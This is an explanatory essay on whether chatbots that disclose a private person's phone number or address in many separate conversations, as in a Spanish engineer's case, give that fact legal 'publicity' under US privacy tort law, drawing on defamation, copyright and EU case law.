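# When many private chatbot disclosures add up to a public privacy harm

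## How chatbots pass on personal information, one conversation at a time

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer one person at a time, in conversations that other users cannot see. Some answers disclose personal information about someone outside the conversation, such as a phone number, home address or medical condition. Each disclosure reaches one person, but the same chatbot serves millions of people and may give the same fact to many of them separately. Privacy law and ethics have long distinguished between telling the public and telling one person, and it is not obvious whether many private disclosures of the same fact count as telling the public.

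A Spanish engineer has experienced such a run of disclosures. Pérez Colomé (2026) told his story in *El extraño caso del hombre*, published by the newspaper El País on 20 November and by the Argentine daily La Nación the same day. The man, who is 39, gives only his first name, Fernando, to keep the problem away from his work. In August an angry woman wrote to him on WhatsApp demanding a refund from an online pharmacy, eight days after placing her order. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

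Another woman then asked him the price of a gynaecological laser treatment, in a message that showed her name and profile photo. A man looking for a used mountain bike sent his budget and his height. After that, the phone calls started. One caller wanted to discuss an order of mangoes in Toledo, and another asked where to bring a car for cleaning. A Russian man looking for work as a cook thought he was writing to a restaurant. ChatGPT had given him the number, next to some text in Cyrillic.

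Fernando counted at least eight messages and calls between August and October. Of those he could trace, one led to ChatGPT and the rest to Gemini Flash. Chatbots disclosed his phone number at least that many times, and possibly far more, since his count includes only people who used the number and reached him.

The chatbots wrongly gave Fernando's real phone number as that of a pharmacy or a restaurant, so strangers who didn't have his name could reach him. The mistake also led a woman to tell him about her health, because she thought he was a clinic. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that his main worry is not knowing who else might get his number.

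### What a language model is, and why its answers vary

A chatbot runs on a language model, which takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The chatbot picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model predicts the most plausible continuation. It has no address book to consult, as Rueda (2026) points out in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, a lay account of the case.

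The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and at each step they adjust the model's weights so that the piece that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into probabilities. When training ends, the model consists of these weights, not a searchable copy of the text. A phone number that appeared once may have almost no effect on them, but one that appeared on hundreds of pages can lead the model to give each digit a high probability of following the last.

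When a model writes a nine-digit number one digit at a time, the chance that it produces a particular number is the product of each digit's probability given the digits before it. If every correct digit has a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole number about 39 times in 100. At 0.5 per digit, it does so about once in 500 attempts. At 0.1 per digit, which is the probability if all ten digits are equally likely, it does so once in a billion.

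Chatbots usually choose each piece of text partly at random, picking likelier pieces more often. Engineers call this sampling, and it is the main reason two people who type the same question can get different answers. Small differences in wording and new versions of the model also shift the probabilities. So one customer who asks for a pharmacy's number may get Fernando's while the next gets the correct one, and neither can tell that the other got a different answer.

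A session is one conversation between one user and a chatbot, seen by nobody else. The text the model uses to write each reply includes the earlier messages in that session, but a stranger who opens a new session starts without them. Two strangers' sessions share the model's weights and, if the chatbot searches, the web.

In practice, a user's chatbot sessions are not completely separate. *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how chatbots such as ChatGPT can carry details from a user's past conversations into that same user's later ones. Companies also pay people to read some conversations. Contractors who review chats to improve Meta's AI told reporters that they come across users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Neither practice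 exposes one user's session to another user, which is the kind of disclosure that matters here.

### Three routes into an answer

A chatbot can reveal personal information by recalling it from its training text. If the model's weights retain enough of a fact to make it a probable output, the right question can bring it out, even if no web page still contains it.

Personal information can also reach an answer through retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web or a set of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. The model's weights may then contain nothing about the person. Retrieved answers carry over the faults of their sources, and dishonest people exploit that. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher whom Rueda quotes, points to cases in which Google's AI summaries displayed fake customer-service numbers that scammers had planted online.

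In the remaining route, the model generates a fact it has no stored copy of. Sometimes it does this by inference. If a company's published email addresses all follow the pattern of first name, dot, surname, a model can write a working address for an employee whose address appears nowhere in its training text. Sometimes it is closer to chance, as when the model fills a gap with a plausible string of digits that happens to be somebody's phone number.

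A person whose phone number a chatbot gives out gets the same call whether the model recalled the number, retrieved it through search, or generated it. But the three routes spread a fact differently. Every session uses the same weights, so a recalled fact is available to anyone who asks a suitable question for as long as the company runs that model. A retrieved fact is available only while the page stays online and the search keeps finding it. A generated fact should vary from one session to the next, unless something in the model makes it tend toward the same result.

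### Recall or generation in Fernando's case

Rueda's explanation is that the model is recalling an association from its training data, where Fernando's number once appeared next to a word like "pharmacy" in an old advertisement, forum or directory. That may be right, but *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that nobody had determined why his number in particular kept appearing, and the two experts whom El País consulted leaned toward different explanations.

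Petrini finds it plausible that the assistants pick up numbers that certain pages associate with businesses. Fernando has had his number only since 2021 and suspects that a company held it before him. This fits the involvement of two rival companies' models, since both could have trained on the same old page. But a single previous owner is unlikely to explain the pharmacy, the mangoes, the car wash, the clinic and the restaurant. A source that listed many businesses, such as an inaccurate directory, would explain the variety better.

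José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests instead that the models may have generated the number without drawing on any business record. If models produced digits evenly, that would be an absurd coincidence. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, which leaves about 190 million possibilities. Even if chatbots had caused people to contact 20 million made-up Spanish mobile numbers over those three months, with every number equally likely, the chance that at least one number would receive eight or more of those contacts is only about one in 15,000.

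Hernández-Orallo argues that models do not produce digits evenly. Some sequences come up far more often than others, and an unlucky subscriber may own one of them. Genbeta's *¿Quién es Elías, el farero?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in fiction, where a lighthouse keeper called Elías turns up very often when people ask AI models for a story. He need not come from a record of a real person, so the example shows that models can invent the same thing repeatedly. It is only an analogy, not evidence about phone numbers, and nine digits in a fixed order are much more specific than a name and a profession.

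Radar Digital reports that a conventional Google search for the number found nothing. That makes live retrieval less likely, but the model could still have recalled the number from its training data, because a page can disappear after a developer has copied it. Google told El País that the cause was possibly a hallucination, the usual term for a false answer that a model gives with full confidence. That doesn't establish where the number came from, because the term covers both attaching a remembered number to the wrong pharmacy and making a number up.

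Asking Gemini Flash the same questions many times with web search switched off would show how likely the model is to produce the number from its weights alone. It would not show whether the model is recalling the number from its training text or tends to generate it without having seen it there. Telling these apart would require searching the training text, which only the developers can do.

### What journalists and researchers got when they asked

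Fernando's case came to light because strangers bothered him, but other evidence comes from deliberate tests. In 2025, the technology news site Futurism gave Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 private people and got back at least 10 correct, current home addresses.

Ten out of 33 is 30 percent. Even if the 33 had been a random sample of the population, so small a test would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent, and a journalist's list of names is unlikely to be a random sample. The count also doesn't show where the addresses came from. A current address suggests retrieval, especially for somebody who moved recently, but a correct answer alone does not prove it. The largest gap for the question of publicity is that one questioner asked about many people, which reveals little about how many questioners would get the same person's address.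 The test can't show whether a second stranger, asking about that person on another day, would have received it.

In the test, chatbots were also asked where a named person lived, whereas Fernando's callers had asked for a shop and reached him instead. Few people will ask a chatbot for a private individual's home address, though those who do may include a stalker or a violent former partner. Requests for a pharmacy's phone number are routine, so a wrong number given in reply can reach many more people, but it does less damage each time.

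In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Her article covered research at the University of Washington by the doctoral student Yael Eiger, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, into how someone can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. The research was ongoing that month, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). This kind of research can prove that a chatbot is able to produce a private person's number, but not how often ordinary users receive one, because researchers, unlike most users, choose their targets and keep trying when a first attempt fails.

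Petrini also mentions a case closer to Fernando's, in which Meta's assistant in WhatsApp gave out a private individual's number instead of a company's. Gemini and ChatGPT have made the same kind of mistake, so it has been reported in three companies' products. None of these reports includes a rate. In controlled tests, researchers have measured how often a model repeats a given training fact, and the results depend heavily on the fact and the question.

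### How private facts get into training

Much of the personal information in training text was already on the web, though often where few people would have looked. Rueda's examples are second-hand sales boards, PDFs and obsolete directories. A person who listed a phone number in a sofa advertisement in 2014 expected a few local buyers to read it and the advertisement to expire. If the page was copied into a training set, a chatbot could repeat the number to anyone, even after the advertisement is gone.

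The other source of personal information is the chats themselves. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that many AI companies say they train their models on users' conversations. Often this is the default, so a user who changes no settings contributes. Most discussion of the practice concerns users' own secrets, but people also write to chatbots about others. Someone who asks how to support a sister through a diagnosis, or pastes in a colleague's email to get help with a reply, shares facts about a person who never used the chatbot and has no setting to opt out. Developers can filter out names and numbers before training, and a model is much less likely to memorize a fact from one chat than one that appears all over the web, but the facts it does memorize from chats like these were never public.

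Training on chats by default could also feed an error back into the system. Each misdirected customer's conversation contains Fernando's number alongside a business's name. If the chatbot invented that association and a company trains a later model on those conversations, the later model could recall it, even though no old directory ever listed the number under that business. There is no evidence that this has happened to Fernando.

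Gemini and ChatGPT gave out Fernando's mobile number as a pharmacy's to one person at a time, and no recipient saw what the others got. If a newspaper had printed the same mistake, it would have reached all its readers at once, and he could have pointed to the page. US privacy law reserves the term "publicity" for matters that reach the public at large, or so many people that they are practically certain to become common knowledge. It is unclear whether giving out the number in separate conversations meets that standard.

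## Publication and publicity: how many people must be told

The publicity standard is part of an American tort called public disclosure of private facts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages. Courts usually take this tort's elements from section 652D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, *Publicity Given to Private Life* (1977). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements to summarise judge-made law, and each state's courts decide how far to follow them.

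Under section 652D, a plaintiff must show that:

- the defendant gave publicity to a matter;
- the matter concerned the plaintiff's private life;
- publicising it would be highly offensive to a reasonable person;
- the public had no legitimate concern with it.

The last three elements exclude a great deal. The Restatement's examples of private life include sexual relations, family quarrels, humiliating illnesses and intimate letters, but not dates of birth, marriages, other matters of public record or anything people leave open to public view. A report that someone fell downstairs and broke an ankle is not offensive enough. Crimes, accidents and other news count as matters of legitimate concern. The section also covers only true statements, and its drafters warned in 1977 that the Supreme Court had not settled whether the First Amendment allows liability for them.

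The publicity standard comes from comment a, the drafters' note on the first element. The matter must be communicated to the public at large, or to enough people that it is "substantially certain to become one of public knowledge". Telling one person or a small group does not qualify. A newspaper article does, even in a paper with a small circulation, and so does a radio broadcast or a speech to a large audience.

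Three illustrations show where the drafters drew the line. A creditor who writes to a debtor's employer about an unpaid debt does not invade the debtor's privacy, but one who puts the same information in his shop window does. A cinema owner who advertises a film by writing to a thousand men about its actress's private life also invades her privacy, even though he uses letters, as the first creditor did.

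### One listener is enough for defamation

Defamation, which concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation, has a much lower threshold. The plaintiff must prove publication, which here means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. A private letter or phone call to a third party is enough.

Law professor Eugene Volokh applies this rule to chatbots in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that a single chatbot answer containing a false accusation is a publication, because defamation law has always covered one-to-one statements. He was responding to people who had argued that a chatbot publishes nothing because it answers one user at a time, in words that may differ for the next user.

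If a chatbot reveals a patient's true diagnosis in a single answer, section 652D offers no remedy unless the diagnosis reaches a wider audience, however much the disclosure hurts the patient. Comment a notes that courts might one day extend the tort to simple disclosure, without publicity, but reports no case that had done so.

### Sixteen managers and one web page

On 4 January 2001 the safety director of Lakeville Motor Express, a Minnesota trucking company, faxed a list of 204 employees' names and Social Security numbers to the managers of 16 freight terminals in six states. Nearly four months later the company's president wrote to the employees to apologise and said that the managers had followed his instructions to return or destroy the list. Some of the employees sued.

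In *Bodah v. Lakeville Motor Express, Inc* (2003), the Minnesota Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's definition of publicity and held that faxing employees' Social Security numbers to 16 managers did not meet it. A lower court had instead asked whether the fax exposed the employees to a significant risk that someone would misuse their numbers. The justices rejected that test because it would let improper use take the place of wide dissemination. They also dismissed as speculation the employees' allegation that the numbers were still "accessible in general".

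An identity thief needs a Social Security number only once, so the number of recipients is a poor measure of that danger. The justices knew that their definition would leave some serious disclosures without a remedy, but they decided that public policy did not justify liability for "egregious but limited" disclosures.

Six years later, in *Yath v. Fairview Clinics, N.P.* (2009), the Minnesota Court of Appeals applied that definition to the web. A clinic employee had looked through the medical file of an acquaintance, Candace Yath, and learned that she had a sexually transmitted disease and a new partner. Someone then created a MySpace page under the name "Rotten Candy", with Yath's photograph and the diagnosis. The page stayed up for a day or two and listed six "friends". The trial judge decided that too few people had seen it.

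The majority on appeal disagreed. They read the Restatement as letting a plaintiff prove publicity with either a communication to the public at large or private communications to so many individuals that the effect is the same. Lakeville's fax was private, so the number of recipients mattered. An open web page is a communication to the public, like a late-night radio broadcast, so it counts as publicity no matter how many people receive it.

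Yath lost this claim anyway, because she had no evidence that the clinic or the one remaining employee had made the page. Johnson, concurring in *Yath v. Fairview Clinics, N.P.*, pointed out that the court therefore did not need to discuss publicity, which weakens the ruling as a precedent.

Judge Johnson also thought the majority's rule too broad. When the Restatement appeared in 1977, judges knew from experience that newspapers and broadcasts had real audiences, so they could presume that the public had received the information. But some web pages have no readers except their owners, so Johnson preferred to rely on evidence about recipients. Yath's real MySpace page had 60 to 80 friends, and there was testimony that someone had sent them the fake page. Yath had asked more than ten of them, and all had seen it. Johnson thought this was enough to put the question to a jury.

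No court in these cases set a minimum number of recipients. In California, Mary Macur sent more than 30 letters accusing a former lover, Bill Kinsey, of murdering his first wife, although a court had acquitted him. Macur argued that "perhaps twenty" recipients did not amount to publicity. In *Kinsey v. Macur* (1980), the California Court of Appeal held that they were enough, because they lived in several states and had nothing in common except a possible acquaintance with Kinsey. The difference between 16 and 20 recipients hardly explains why Lakeville's employees lost and Kinsey won. The California court relied on the variety of the audience, whereas Lakeville's 16 managers all belonged to one freight network.

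### When a small audience is the one that matters

Some courts have gone further and accepted disclosure to a small group if its members matter to the plaintiff. In one case, the Michigan Department of Labor dismissed Robert Beaumont, a safety supervisor and Army reserve officer. Its personnel director then wrote to an Army office to check his military duties. The letter also called Beaumont "extremely disloyal and insubordinate" and mocked his health.

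In *Beaumont v. Brown* (1977), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court let Beaumont's case go to a jury. The majority reasoned that telling embarrassing facts to people with no connection to someone does not seriously interfere with that person's privacy, but telling people whose knowledge would embarrass him can. For a private individual, this "particular public" may consist of colleagues, neighbours, relatives or fellow church members. The majority declined to set a number of people who must be told, calling that a "numbers game". Justice Coleman, dissenting, did not think a letter from one employer to another could be publicity, even if staff in the recipient's office passed it around.

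The Appellate Court of Illinois adopted the exception in *Miller v. Motorola, Inc.* (1990), where the known audience was much smaller. Joy Miller had told her employer's nurse about her mastectomy, and the nurse had assured her that the information was confidential. A co-worker later told Miller that she had heard about the operation. Miller came to believe that many other colleagues knew too, and she took early retirement after 23 years. The court allowed her claim to proceed even though her complaint identified only one colleague who knew. The Minnesota Supreme Court considered both decisions in *Bodah* and rejected the exception, so the same disclosure to colleagues can be publicity in Illinois but not in Minnesota.

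Under the exception, how much a chatbot's disclosure counts depends on who receives it. Fernando's callers were strangers who wanted a pharmacy or a restaurant, so under the reasoning in *Beaumont*, telling them about him would barely count. But someone who asks a chatbot about a named private individual usually has a reason to be curious, perhaps as a neighbour, an employer or a former partner. The Michigan judges thought disclosure to people like these was harmful, so a handful of such answers could matter more than hundreds given to strangers.

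The exception protects people better from embarrassment than from danger. A stranger can use a home address to do serious harm, and the person who lives there may not know that the stranger exists.

### People told and people able to look

The two opinions in *Yath* amount to competing tests of publicity. Johnson's depends mainly on how many people actually received the fact, while the majority's depends on whether the public could see it. Both tests are hard to apply to a chatbot.

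The majority distinguished Lakeville's fax from the MySpace page because the fax travelled through a private medium and went to a finite group of people whom the court could identify. A chatbot's answer also travels privately, but anybody may ask, so nobody can list the recipients in advance.

If publicity depends on whether people can look, a chatbot resembles the creditor's shop window. Volokh similarly argues that a court should find that a web page's owner gave publicity to what is on it, even though its readers come one at a time, perhaps one today and another next week. He also points to US copyright law, which treats a transmission as public even if people receive it in separate places at different times.

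The comparison with a web page works best for a fact that the chatbot gives almost every time, because a web page shows every visitor the same text and a chatbot's answers vary. If a fact appears in one answer in 10,000, most people who look will not find it. A test based only on whether people could obtain a fact would also be strange, because it would count a fact as publicised if a determined researcher could extract it after thousands of attempts, even if no ordinary user had seen it. The Minnesota Supreme Court's treatment of the phrase "accessible in general" suggests that judges would resist such a test.

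Counting the people told avoids that problem but leaves the plaintiff short of evidence. Yath could ask her friends whether they had seen the page, but Fernando cannot find the people missing from his count of eight, which is half the number of managers who received Lakeville's fax. Only the companies could have records of those people's conversations. Even a high count might not meet the Restatement's test, which is whether the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge, because a customer who reaches the wrong person has little reason to pass the phone number on.

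Johnson's opinion allows a court to presume publicity without counting recipients if the method of communication makes it substantially certain that the public got the information. Applying this to a chatbot would mean estimating how many people ask the relevant question and how often the answer contains the fact. A fact that appears consistently in answers to a popular question could meet the standard, but being available to anyone who asks would not be enough if the question is obscure and the answer rarely contains the fact.

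In *AI, IoT, GPT, and the Need for Resurgent Rights of Privacy*, a 2025 article in the Mississippi Law Journal, Losavio suggests that publicity may require one-to-many dissemination rather than a single e-mail or text message. He adds that even a single message may create liability, because the technology can spread it widely afterwards. In his account, AI finds or creates the offensive material, and people spread it through the internet and social media. A chatbot that answers the public both produces the material and spreads it, but each recipient sees only one answer.

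### How far a fact would spread

In *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy*, the legal scholar Strahilevitz (2005) argued that courts should treat the boundary between public and private as an empirical matter. He focused on the tort's private-life element, under which courts decide whether a fact is still private after the plaintiff has shared it with some people. American courts disagreed widely about this. Under Georgia law a person could tell dozens of people, perhaps even tens of thousands of strangers, without necessarily making a fact public, while under Ohio law telling four co-workers was enough to make it public.

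Under Strahilevitz's test, a fact was already public if it would have become widely known without the defendant's actions. A small group may be more likely to spread a fact than a large one, so besides counting the people who know it, a judge should consider who they are, what they would gain by repeating it, which social norms restrain them, and whether it means anything without other information.

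The phone number in an old sofa advertisement would have stayed obscure without a chatbot, because the few people who read the ad had no reason to repeat the number. Under Strahilevitz's test it was still private, even though anyone could have opened the page. The Restatement suggests otherwise, because it excludes liability for giving further publicity to what people themselves leave open to the public eye.

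Under the majority's rule in *Yath*, posting a fact on an open page makes it public regardless of how many people look. A plaintiff can use this rule to argue that a chatbot open to everyone gives publicity too, but the AI company can reply that a fact it copied from an open page was already public. Strahilevitz's approach avoids this problem because it depends on how far the fact would really have spread.

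It has its own weakness when several companies train on the same pages. Google could argue that ChatGPT would have spread Fernando's number anyway, and OpenAI could argue the same about Gemini. If courts accepted both arguments, each company would escape liability because of the other.

Strahilevitz's factors also help with the publicity element, because deciding whether a matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge means predicting how it will spread. Fernando's callers did not know one another and had no interest in his number once they realised their mistake. Almost all of the spread came from the chatbots. By contrast, a single answer giving a patient's diagnosis to a curious neighbour could set off gossip among people who know the patient.

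### Three reasons to doubt that the tort reaches chatbots

Volokh expects the tort to play a small part in AI cases and gives three reasons in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*. The incidents reported in 2025 and 2026 support some of his argument.

He starts from the premise that private facts, such as unpublished sexual or medical details, seldom appear in training data, which comes largely from public sources. The type of fact disclosed in the reported cases fits this, because the chatbots gave out phone numbers and home addresses. Strahilevitz uses his own shoe size as an example of a fact that hardly anyone knows but that a court would not find highly offensive to reveal. A phone number is closer to that than to a diagnosis, so Fernando would probably fail on offensiveness even if he could prove publicity. Home addresses are harder to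 classify. They often appear in public records, but revealing the address of a woman hiding from a violent partner could well be highly offensive.

The point about training data is weaker, because many companies train on users' conversations, which can include details about other people that were never public. Volokh noted that ChatGPT appeared to block answers about sexual and medical history, but added that other models might not.

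Volokh also argues that a false answer discloses no private fact. On that view, Fernando's real injury can go uncovered because the link to a business was false, even though the number was his. The customers thought they had learned something about a pharmacy, so a court would probably find that the answer revealed nothing about Fernando's private life. False light, a related tort that covers publicity portraying someone falsely and offensively, would not help him either, because the answers never mentioned him.

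This defence would not cover accurate answers, such as the correct home addresses that Grok gave Futurism. Volokh accepts that a model may state a true fact about someone's private life by accident.

His remaining reason is that the tort generally requires intentional behaviour, so carelessness would not be enough. *Bodah* offers some support, since the justices said that unreasonableness is not an element of the tort. Section 652D does not expressly require intent, whereas the Restatement's section on false light requires the defendant to know that the portrayal is false or to recklessly disregard that possibility. Still, giving publicity to something normally involves deciding to communicate it. Lakeville's safety director chose to send his fax, but there is no sign that anyone at Google or OpenAI chose to give out Fernando's number.

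That defence weakens once a company knows about the problem. Google has known of Fernando's case at least since it answered El País's questions. If a company knew which number its chatbot was giving out and left the model unchanged, it could no longer call the next disclosure an accident. That is why Volokh would make companies block specific outputs after a complaint. Even then, Fernando would still have to prove publicity and persuade a court that a mobile number is a private fact whose disclosure is highly offensive.

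### One sceptical reader

An early defamation ruling shows how much can depend on who reads a chatbot's answer. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. According to *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025), OpenAI argued, among other things, that ChatGPT's output was not a publication.

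In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment for OpenAI on other grounds, ending the case without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because of ChatGPT's warnings and the contradictions in its output. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that the answer had not harmed him. Riehl had doubted the answer from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

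One reader may be enough for publication, but the plaintiff may still recover nothing. A reader's doubts protect the subject of a true disclosure much less. Riehl checked the accusation and found it false, but a neighbour who checks a true diagnosis may confirm it. Warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes would not have helped Fernando either, because his phone rang as soon as somebody tried the number.

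Lambert lists questions the ruling leaves open, including what happens when many people receive the same output or when the recipient believes it. A July 2026 review on the media-law blog Inforrm adds that the size of the audience is hard to establish because answers vary between users.

Another suit that Lambert describes comes closer to these questions. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued in Minnesota in March 2025 over a false AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The company says customers stopped dealing with it after seeing the claim online. If those customers each found it in their own searches, the court may have to decide how to treat several private readings of the same falsehood. Judge Cason did not have to decide this because only Riehl received the answer about Walters.

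## Whether separate private disclosures can be added together

A court could treat the private readings in the Wolf River Electric case as many small events or as a single large event. The same choice arises with true private facts. The choice is difficult partly because a chatbot's disclosures can add up in three different ways.

Repetition occurs when the same fact about one person reaches many recipients in separate sessions, as Fernando's phone number did at least eight times. Each recipient is one more person who can misuse the fact or pass it on.

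Assembly means gathering different facts about one person into a profile. It depends less on the number of sessions than on who is asking. If a chatbot tells one stranger where a woman works, another which street she lives on and a third when she goes to the gym, none of them learns her routine. Someone who asks all three questions does learn it, as does someone who asks one broad question and gets a summary. The mosaic theory, which holds that harmless fragments can deserve protection as a collection, is about this kind of assembly.

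The total across people includes disclosures about many people, each of whom may suffer only one. In Futurism's test, Grok gave out at least ten correct home addresses, each for a different person. If a chatbot wrote a billion answers a day and one in a million wrongly included somebody's private number, it would make 1,000 disclosures a day, possibly about 1,000 different people. A regulator could reasonably act on that total, but none of those people could claim that the public had learned their number.

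Publicity concerns how many people learn a matter about one plaintiff, so repetition is the kind of adding that could amount to it.

### Harm that no single step contains

KC, Neekhra and colleagues, of Truth Audit Labs in Delhi, draw a different distinction in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026). In what they call a cumulative case, every step adds some risk, and a person who examined that step alone could notice and correct the problem. In a compositional case, a person who examined any single step would rightly find nothing wrong, because the harm appears only in the sequence. In their everyday example, a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions it in passing at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer.

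They set three conditions for a compositional privacy harm:

1. Each step is lawful when taken alone.
2. Each step is necessary, so that without it the information would not have reached the point where it caused harm.
3. The chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information, or a legal rule protecting it, and this has a real effect on that person.

Their main example is hypothetical. A cancer survivor, who has a legal right not to declare a past diagnosis to insurers, tells a chatbot with its memory switched on that she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. The answers it drafts leave out the diagnosis but mention her routine hospital check-ups and the time she took off work for her health. The insurer's software then rates her as a higher risk, even though the insurer never had access to the chatbot.

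KC and colleagues concede that a critic could call the drafting step already unlawful, in which case their first condition fails. The survivor is also sharing facts about herself, whereas a chain about a third party might start with a man who asks a chatbot how to support his sister through an illness. The company trains a new model on the conversation, and that model reveals the diagnosis to one of the sister's coworkers. The coworker would not have learned it if any of these steps had been missing.

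Repetition is different because no single disclosure is necessary. If one of Fernando's eight known callers had never received his number, he would still have had the other seven. But repetition isn't a clear cumulative case either. A reviewer could find the mistake in a single answer by dialling the number, but would not find publicity there, because one recipient is too few. A company that checked its chatbot's answers for publicity one at a time could therefore pass all of them.

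### The argument for adding

The case for treating repetition as publicity rests on four premises:

1. A chatbot gives many strangers the same private fact about one person.
2. Telling them separately exposes that person as much as telling them together.
3. The disclosures are one party's course of conduct.
4. Equal exposure wrongs the same interest.

If all four are true, and telling the strangers together would have wronged the person, then telling them one at a time does too.

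American courts accept this reasoning for letters. In *Kinsey v. Macur*, the California court counted the recipients of Macur's separate letters together. In an example from the Restatement, a cinema owner invades an actress's privacy by writing to a thousand men. So the dispute is mainly about whether a chatbot's answers are similar enough to one person's letters.

The first premise is open to doubt because answers vary. A thousand people who ask similar questions may not get the same fact, and hardly anybody asks about most private individuals. The premise can hold despite some variation, because it needs only enough answers to contain the fact. Fernando's callers prove that it held for one phone number on a small scale. Whether it holds on a large scale is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how often models repeat a particular fact from their training text.

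### Telling people together or one by one

One objection to adding separate disclosures together is that they leave out much of what makes publicity hurt. Publicity usually creates common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People who read about a neighbour's affair in the local paper know that the rest of the street has read it too, so they can joke about it or openly avoid him. Forty people who each learn of the affair from a chatbot may all believe that they are the only one who knows, and say nothing. A large part of shame is facing people who know and knowing that they have discussed it.

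For some harms, though, one recipient is enough. A stalker can use a woman's address, or a nuisance caller her phone number, even if nobody else has it. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of doing the harm, the probability that at least one of *n* recipients does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in 10,000, that probability is about 9.5 percent for 1,000 recipients. The result is the same whether the 1,000 learn the address on the same evening or over several years in separate sessions.

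Damage to reputation falls in between. Forty employers who each discover an applicant's old conviction can each reject him without knowing about the others, and he may never find out why. But gossip and shunning by a whole town require people to know what others know. Separate disclosures can also be harder to correct. A newspaper can print a correction for roughly the same readers, but a user who got a wrong answer from a chatbot last month may never ask again.

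The second premise is therefore true of harms that one person can inflict, partly true of reputation and mostly false of public humiliation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the publicity tort, which is aimed at facts about sex, illness and family life, where shame matters most. The argument for adding disclosures together is strongest for phone numbers and home addresses, but judges are less likely to find it highly offensive to reveal those.

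### When each user asked

Macur chose her recipients and wrote every letter, whereas a chatbot company builds a system that discloses information in response to questions from users it did not select. An opponent of the third premise can therefore argue that a thousand answers to a thousand unrelated people are separate events, each started by a different user.

Copyright courts have considered much the same objection, because copyright owners control public performances but not private ones. In *Cablevision* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a service that let a cable company's customers record programmes on its servers. The system made a separate copy for each customer and played it only to them. The court held that the customer made the copy, and that playing it back was not a public performance because only one household could receive each transmission.

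Aereo, a start-up that streamed broadcast television, built its service around that reasoning. It assigned each viewer a tiny antenna and made a personal copy of the programme for that viewer. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Aereo was still performing to the public. Justice Breyer, for the majority, reasoned that a company that sends the same programme to many people is transmitting it to them, however many separate transmissions it uses. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that Aereo did not perform because its subscribers chose the programmes. The majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to cable television, which Congress had meant to cover, and left cloud storage and other services for later cases. A lawyer for Fernando could borrow Breyer's reasoning, but it does not bind a court in a privacy case.

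The European Court of Justice had gone further in *Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE) v Rafael Hoteles* (2006), holding that a hotel communicates broadcasts to the public when it sends the signal to televisions in its guests' rooms. It reasoned that guests "quickly succeed each other" and together form a fairly large group, and it looked at the cumulative effects of making the works available to all of them. It mattered little to the court that each room on its own had limited value to the hotel, and the privacy of a bedroom was irrelevant. The court's press release, *The distribution of a signal by means of television sets* (2006), explains that a right covering works that people watch where and when they choose would be meaningless if it excluded private places.

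The court held the hotel responsible even though guests had to switch the television on themselves, because the hotel had intervened in full knowledge of the consequences to give them access. *The dental surgery, the hotel bedroom and ‘communication to the public’* (2012) discusses this requirement, which the court calls the "indispensable role" of the user, meaning the hotel. It also discusses a case about a dentist in Turin who played music in his surgery. The court found no communication to the public in that case, because few patients were present at once and successive patients did not generally hear the same recordings. In that respect, a chatbot that repeats one number to different people is more like the hotel than the dentist.

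### A chatbot case in Luxembourg

The same court is now considering how this reasoning applies to chatbots, in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over Gemini answers based on its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions do not bind the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would find that a chatbot generally makes an article available to the public when the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to users' questions about it. In his view, the copying must be close enough that a reader no longer needs the original.

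The word "systematically" means that a pattern across many private answers has to be proved, and one answer may show little. Like Company's example was a single question from an unknown user, who wanted a summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned. Szpunar thought this example probably did not meet his test.

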